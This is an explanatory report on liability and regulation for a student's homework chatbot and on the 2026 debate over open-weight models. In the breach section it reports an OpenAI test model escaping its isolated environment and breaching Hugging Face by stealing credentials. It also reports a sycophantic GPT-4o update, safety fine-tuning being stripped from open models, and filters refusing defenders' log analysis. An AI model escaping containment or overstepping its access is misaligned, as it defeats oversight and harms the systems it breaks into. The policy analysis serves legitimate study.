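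The sixteen-line program probably falls outside the definition because it loses everything when the page closes. If a student adds memory and a warm personality, which takes a few more lines, the program comes much closer to meeting it. The roleplay chatbots that UpGuard found on open servers would probably qualify if Californians could use them and they kept their conversations going.

Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The prepared reply in the guard-model code tells students to talk to a trusted adult, but it would also need to include a hotline or text line. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and, from July 2027, report to the state once a year. An injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per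 violation, plus legal fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that this right to sue could lead to significant claims.

A second law, Adam's Law, is more relevant to the girl's question. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties starting on 1 July. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators who admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging disordered eating. They must also assess risks before release, undergo independent audits and let outsiders report incidents. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this.

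Operators must also determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong report that asking visitors to state their age would not be enough under the state's proposed rules. A student with a web page would therefore realistically have to protect everyone. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education, but not schools or their pupils, so a sixteen-year-old could have duties that a university offering the same bot would not.

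Colorado's 2026 chatbot law could apply to the homework helper even if it isn't a companion chatbot. According to Eichen and Leong, the law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

### Who pays for a harmful answer in the United States?

American courts haven't settled who is liable for text that a model writes. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over information that somebody else provided. Hugging Face can probably rely on it for the code and descriptions that builders upload. The law probably doesn't protect anyone for an answer that a model composes, because no other person wrote the words. Its two original sponsors have said it shouldn't cover such answers.

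Early cases have had different outcomes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability and negligence claims against the companion chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case later settled without a final ruling. That same month, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who saw the statement didn't believe it.

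If the girl's family sued the student, they would probably have to show that a builder owes visitors a duty of care, that the student was careless, and that the answer caused the harm. The Georgia ruling is a practical reason to display a warning. A warning would protect the builder less if a child followed the advice, and less still if the builder knew about earlier bad answers and did nothing.

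### What the law asks of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies that store what their users upload. A host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but once it learns of the material, it must remove it quickly or risk liability. It must also provide a way to report such material and give reasons for removals.

The Digital Services Act fits chatbots poorly. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) point out in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that its moderation rules concern content that users provide, while the AI Act covers chatbots but doesn't address content moderation. The homework helper's code is clearly a user's upload, but a model writes a crash-diet answer for one girl. That answer probably isn't illegal, and Hugging Face couldn't remove it anyway, because it disappears when she closes the page.

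Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to society. Hugging Face has 18 million registered users worldwide, well below that threshold, though the official count used for the threshold can include visitors without accounts.

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users can encounter each other's content, such as Hugging Face, where people publish models and Spaces for others to use. In a 2024 open letter, the regulator Ofcom said that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share on such services. The homework helper on a school's own website would probably be outside the Act, because visitors can't see each other's messages and the bot doesn't search the web. That may change, because the British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

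Australia directly regulates platforms that distribute AI models. An industry standard in force since December 2024 gives them specific duties aimed at material such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content. Hugging Face's rule that uploaders take steps against such material, described earlier, is probably a response to the standard. The platform faces fines of up to A$49.5 million for breaking the standard, so it has a reason to enforce the rule. The Australian regulator, eSafety, mentions reports of uploaded models that can produce adult or non-consensual material, although Hugging Face says it removes models that break its policies. The standard doesn't cover dieting advice.

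### What licences add

A licence creates duties between the builder and the model's developer. It normally gives the girl no rights against either of them.

The homework helper's model has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark changed files. These conditions have little effect on the student's Space, which calls a model run by another company and doesn't distribute a copy. They would apply if the student uploaded a fine-tuned version. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence also disclaim the developer's liability as far as the law allows.

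Other licences restrict what people may do with a model. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids using it to promote self-harm, including eating disorders, and requires builders to tell users about known dangers of their system. A student who switches the homework helper to Llama 3.1 therefore takes on a contractual duty closely related to the girl's question, probably without noticing.

Such restrictions are supposed to still apply when someone passes the model on. The Responsible AI Licences that accompanied models such as BLOOM in 2022 require anyone who shares a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Meta requires people who distribute a version of Llama 3.1 to include its licence and to begin the new model's name with "Llama".

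In practice, a model's licence restrictions are often dropped when it is built into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application had a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions. Not all of these are violations, because programmers may license their own code freely even if it calls a restricted model. But someone who copies the project will see only the permissive licence.

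People often break the conditions of permissive licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. It found that 95.8% of the models lacked the required licence text and that only 5.75% of the applications kept a proper notice for the model they used. Missing licence text or notices rarely hurt anyone, but their absence suggests that few builders read the terms, including any about safety.

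Enforcement seems to be rare, and there is no well-known case of a developer suing a hobbyist over a model's use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright protects model parameters. If it doesn't, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. A student who downloads a stranger's quantized copy with no licence attached may never have agreed to the developer's terms.

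### Where responsibility falls through

If the tool is free, the girl may have a claim in theory, but not against anyone who can pay it. She has no contract with the student, and the EU's product liability rules probably don't apply. The student, a teenager, is also unlikely to have savings or insurance. OpenAI's licence disclaims liability to the student, and OpenAI had no direct dealings with the girl. Hugging Face can say that it didn't know about the tool's answer.

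An anonymous builder is harder to hold responsible, and a Hugging Face username need not reveal who is behind it. A court can order a platform to hand over its information about a user, but getting the order takes a lawyer, and the platform may have only a throwaway email address. Hugging Face can delete the Space much sooner, which protects later visitors but doesn't help the girl.

It is also harder to hold people responsible across borders. The AI Act can apply to builders outside the EU, but the European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU shouldn't be enough on its own to make it apply. If a Dutch teenager finds a chatbot that an American student made for one class, the American probably has no duties under the Act. Open models are exempt from the rule that developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, so authorities may have nobody in the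 EU to contact about them.

### Should the law leave small tools alone?

The heaviest duties would stop most student projects, because a hobbyist can't pay for an independent audit or build linked accounts for parents. When California considered a companion bill with matching amendments, the American Innovators Network objected that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis. A class project has even less money than a start-up. Strict rules could also push students from public Spaces to private servers, where no platform can see a problem or take a tool down. And no regulator could inspect the tens of thousands of Spaces that appear each month, so the costs would fall on honest beginners, since careless ones would ignore the rules.

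The case against an exemption is that a bad answer does the same harm whoever built the bot. A California Legislature analysis of Adam's Law describes a market with several leading companies and "thousands of knockoffs". Exempting them all would leave many children unprotected, and businesses could pose as hobbyists to qualify. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego told the Assembly that the companion bill didn't go far enough.

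Both sides have a point, because some duties take much more work than others. It seems reasonable to require every public chatbot to tell visitors they are talking to an AI, refer them to a crisis line and give an address for complaints, since these take only a few lines of code. Audits and formal risk assessments make more sense once a tool has a certain number of users or earns its builder money. California applies nearly all of these duties to anyone whose bot counts as a companion and admits children, while the EU requires little more of most chatbot builders than an AI notice and a mark on generated content. Neither has a rule designed for very small projects, such as a sixteen-year-old's free Space with thirty users.

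Lawmakers could also put more of the duty on companies that can meet it cheaply. Hugging Face's chatbot template could include the notice and the crisis line by default, like the filters discussed earlier. A regulator could then check one company instead of thousands of students.

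## Should the release of open models be restricted?

Limits on releasing the most powerful open-weight models would probably not protect a girl who asks a home-made homework helper how to lose ten kilos before a school dance, because such tools mostly run on much smaller models. The case for limits is stronger for the most powerful models because they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

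The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when China's Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an industry letter defending open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

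### The case for open release

Twenty-five companies and organizations signed the first version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face and Ollama, according to the copy on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026).

The signatories wrote mainly about businesses, but most of their arguments also apply to a student. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note in the International AI Safety Report, while anyone can download a finished one and change it. A class can fine-tune a small model and see how its answers change, or adapt it to a minority language that large companies neglect. Small models also save money. The signatories want organizations to keep expensive frontier models for hard problems, and a small model is enough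 for a bot that gives hints about fractions. Running the model on the student's own laptop also keeps classmates' questions private.

Open weights also let outsiders do research that would need the developer's permission if the model were closed. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Kaya's quantization experiment, described earlier, required access to the model's parameters because it added errors to them.

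The signatories' last main argument is that closed models make people dependent on a few companies. A customer of a closed model can lose access, pay more or find that the model has changed overnight. François and colleagues make a similar point about safety, since a builder who controls the whole system won't be surprised by an update. Users could not decline the update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flattering, but central control also let OpenAI later withdraw it from all of them.

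Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and six weeks after the letter, Huang cited it when he announced the purchase of Hugging Face. Anthropic, the most prominent company that didn't sign, sells access to closed models.

### The July 2026 breach

Supporters of open models soon had an example to point to. In July an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, using a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent that took many thousands of separate actions, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the agent had altered public models or Spaces, but it advised users to replace their access tokens, which for the student would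 include the one the homework helper uses.

Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the stolen keys in the log outside the company.

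In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, said open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle.

The attacker in the Hugging Face breach turned out to be a closed model. OpenAI announced that models it was testing had found a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software, used it to reach the internet from their isolated test environment, and caused the breach (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). So a model can do harm even if its weights are kept secret. But OpenAI could stop running its own models, whereas nobody could have stopped every copy if the weights had been published online.

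The breach supports a narrower conclusion than the one Sacks drew. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Companies could also approve defenders for special access in advance. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says some companies already give such access to people who research defence, though academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

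The breach also involved a much larger open model than a beginner's. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At four bits each, they take up about 377 GB (753 × 4 ÷ 8), while the 20 billion parameters of gpt-oss-20b, the homework helper's model, would take up 10 GB (20 × 4 ÷ 8).

### The case for limits

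Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, they can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. Bengio and colleagues add that every tool built with the model inherits the flaw.

The developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Casper and colleagues point out that filters released alongside an open model can be valuable, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

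The safeguards inside an open model are also easy to remove. Teams that try to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning often report that their defences survive thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences held for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Resisting thousands of steps might not help much either, because an attacker could run that many in minutes for tens of dollars.

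The letter's signatories accept much of this. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they disagree about the remedy, largely because they expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers. Many people can then look for weaknesses and fix them, as they do with open-source software.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in a statement of 27 July that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he thinks attackers could benefit more than defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

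The defenders' advantage seems more plausible for software, since a fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but the owners have to install it. Hardly any of the outdated Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues tracked were later upgraded. Better tools for finding flaws may therefore help a company like Hugging Face but leave a hobbyist's forgotten server more exposed.

### What does an open model add to existing risks?

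In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to test such claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone can misuse a model, a search engine or a library, so they asked how much harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing technology. They called this the marginal risk. To estimate it, an analyst:

1. names a specific threat, such as phishing emails;
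2. works out how serious it is without open models;
3. checks how well existing defences cope with it;
4. looks for evidence of what open models add;
5. asks how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor's group found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps and so couldn't show whether open models made misuse worse. Later in 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended monitoring the risks. Models have improved a lot since then, so that conclusion is now less reliable than the method.

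**A small model in a student's chatbot.** One more eight-billion-parameter model is of almost no extra use to a criminal, who can already choose from thousands, including many with their refusals removed. The effect on the girl is less clear. She could find a crash diet with a search engine in seconds, so the model gives her little new information. But if she would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, which has protections for teenagers, the homework helper may well be worse for her. Most of that difference comes from the missing controls around the model. If the student had built the same page on a closed model, the provider might have filtered the answer, but the page would still have no age check and no address for complaints.

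Small models can still add a lot of risk in other areas. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. People also commonly use early versions of Stable Diffusion, which have only about a billion parameters, to make sexual deepfakes. A rule that covered only very large models would miss these models.

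The possible harm from a frontier-scale open model is much greater. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities from a meeting of AI safety experts, reports that AI now beats PhD-level experts on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse. It also reports that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A model with these abilities could add a good deal of risk if nobody monitored its use.

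How much risk an open model adds depends on what else attackers could use. Skilled attackers often get past the safeguards on closed models, so the added risk is smaller than it first appears. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. If Kimi K3 is already available, releasing a slightly better American model may add little risk.

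Every developer can use this argument, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose ten releases each raise the risk of a serious attack by 5% over the previous level. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Bengio and colleagues warn about this effect in the International AI Safety Report. The test also favors whoever releases second, because the first dangerous model adds to the existing risk against which everyone measures the next one.

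Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If defenders use a closed model during those months to find and fix software flaws, the open model that follows does less damage. A short delay could therefore help protect software, but it would help very little against a biological threat that takes years to counter.

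### Would limits on the largest models affect home-made tools?

Restricting the release of very large models would have almost no direct effect on a tool that runs on a laptop. Models above 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of Hugging Face's all-time downloads, and a student couldn't load one such as GLM-5.2 on an ordinary computer. A Space that calls a hosted model could use a very large one, but if that model disappeared, the student would probably switch to another.

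Restricting the release of large models could indirectly leave hobbyists with fewer good small ones, because developers often train small models on the answers of large ones. DeepSeek used this technique, called distillation, to make its popular small versions of R1. But a company can keep its largest model closed and still release small ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Small models also keep getting better. A limit based on what a model can do might exempt every model that fits on a laptop today but restrict some laptop-sized models in a few years. That would be reasonable if those models had become dangerous, but a student might find that the next version of a familiar model was unavailable.

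Restricting small models now would do more harm than good. It would hinder students, while anyone who wanted to misuse a model could still use one of the millions of copies already on people's computers. Nobody can recall a model once it is released, so caution is warranted beforehand, and a later ban is unlikely to achieve much.

### Where else could someone intervene?

The table compares six options other than restricting release, in roughly the order in which they would affect a model on its way to a student's chatbot.

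| Intervention | Evidence that it works | Cost to legitimate users | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | good for some dangerous science, weak for general behaviour | gaps in the model's knowledge | many safety researchers; several large developers report doing it |
| Testing before release | can reveal dangers, but its effect on harm is unmeasured | delays, and expense for small developers unless they are exempt | Anthropic and many safety researchers |
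| Staged or gated access | little direct evidence | waiting and rejected requests | Casper and colleagues; Meta gates many Llama models |
| Platform duties | removal deters casual users, but copies survive | mistaken removals | Australia's government, for the worst material |
| Safer templates | indirect | false alarms and extra requests | François and colleagues want easier, standard safety tools |
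| Teaching | apparently untested | lesson time | François and colleagues want practical guidance for developers |

Filtering training data removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Bengio and colleagues write in the International AI Safety Report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

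That filter also threw out many harmless documents. A homework helper whose model had read very little about viruses might be harder to misuse, but it might also be worse at helping with biology. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science, and poorly for general behaviour such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information from a scientific paper that somebody pastes into the chat. Filtering is close to useless for the girl's question, because a model can hardly learn about nutrition without learning how people lose weight.

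Testing before release has the broadest support of any measure, at least in principle. Anthropic wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei notes that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but by the time an open-weight model has caused harm, copies of it will be widespread.

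Tests of an open model should cover the most harmful version someone could make from it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes before release, and reported that the altered versions didn't reach the company's threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten popular model families from 2025, each from a different developer, and found such a test only for gpt-oss. Six of the ten mentioned selecting data for safety and none mentioned a staged release, though developers may do more than they report. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

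A staged release gives a developer time to notice problems and change its plans. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. A developer can also let people download only part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. This makes the model slow because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part. Gating, which requires people to request access before they download a model, hinders students more than it hinders criminals, who can download an ungated copy.

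Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove models after release. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though not for motivated ones. The main difficulty is finding the models to remove among millions, and Casper and colleagues say there is no infrastructure for testing models on that scale. A duty to act on clear reports would be much easier to meet than a duty to examine every model.

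Only templates and teaching directly address the controls that beginners leave out. François and colleagues note that most closed models come with some built-in filters when developers use them over the internet, while people who use open models have to assemble their own from tools that often don't work together. A template could include filters that are already assembled. The best evidence is still the handful of image Spaces whose filter came with the model. No published study seems to have compared students who started from a safer template with students who started from an empty file, or tested whether a lesson on safety changes what students publish. A summer camp could run such an experiment with two classes.

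Templates are the most promising of the six for home-made tools because they are cheap, students can undo them, and they would work even if every open model stayed available. They would do nothing to stop an attacker with a frontier model. For that threat, testing before release seems the best place to start, and any restriction should depend on the results.

### What are governments doing?

The US government has sent mixed signals. Forlini reports that in June 2026 it used export controls to block distribution of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would review whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions on them, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open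 source AI*. Anthropic says that by then the administration had also moved towards safety testing before release.

No general American ban on open weights appears to have followed. In its July statement, Anthropic instead urged the government to stop sales of powerful chips to China and to crack down on chip smuggling and large-scale distillation. These measures could slow the release of Chinese open models without banning any.

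In late September 2026, Hall reported that Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in the United States that week. Hall argues that the spread of powerful open models shows the limits of any safety approach that depends on developers keeping control of their technology.

Other governments mostly favour openness with conditions. The EU exempts open models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness" of AI models essential.

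A rule about a model's country of origin could affect students much more than a rule about its size. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most popular for laptops, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, is an American company. If the US government barred American companies from using or hosting Chinese models, many beginners would have to replace the model in their chatbot, even if it was small and harmless.
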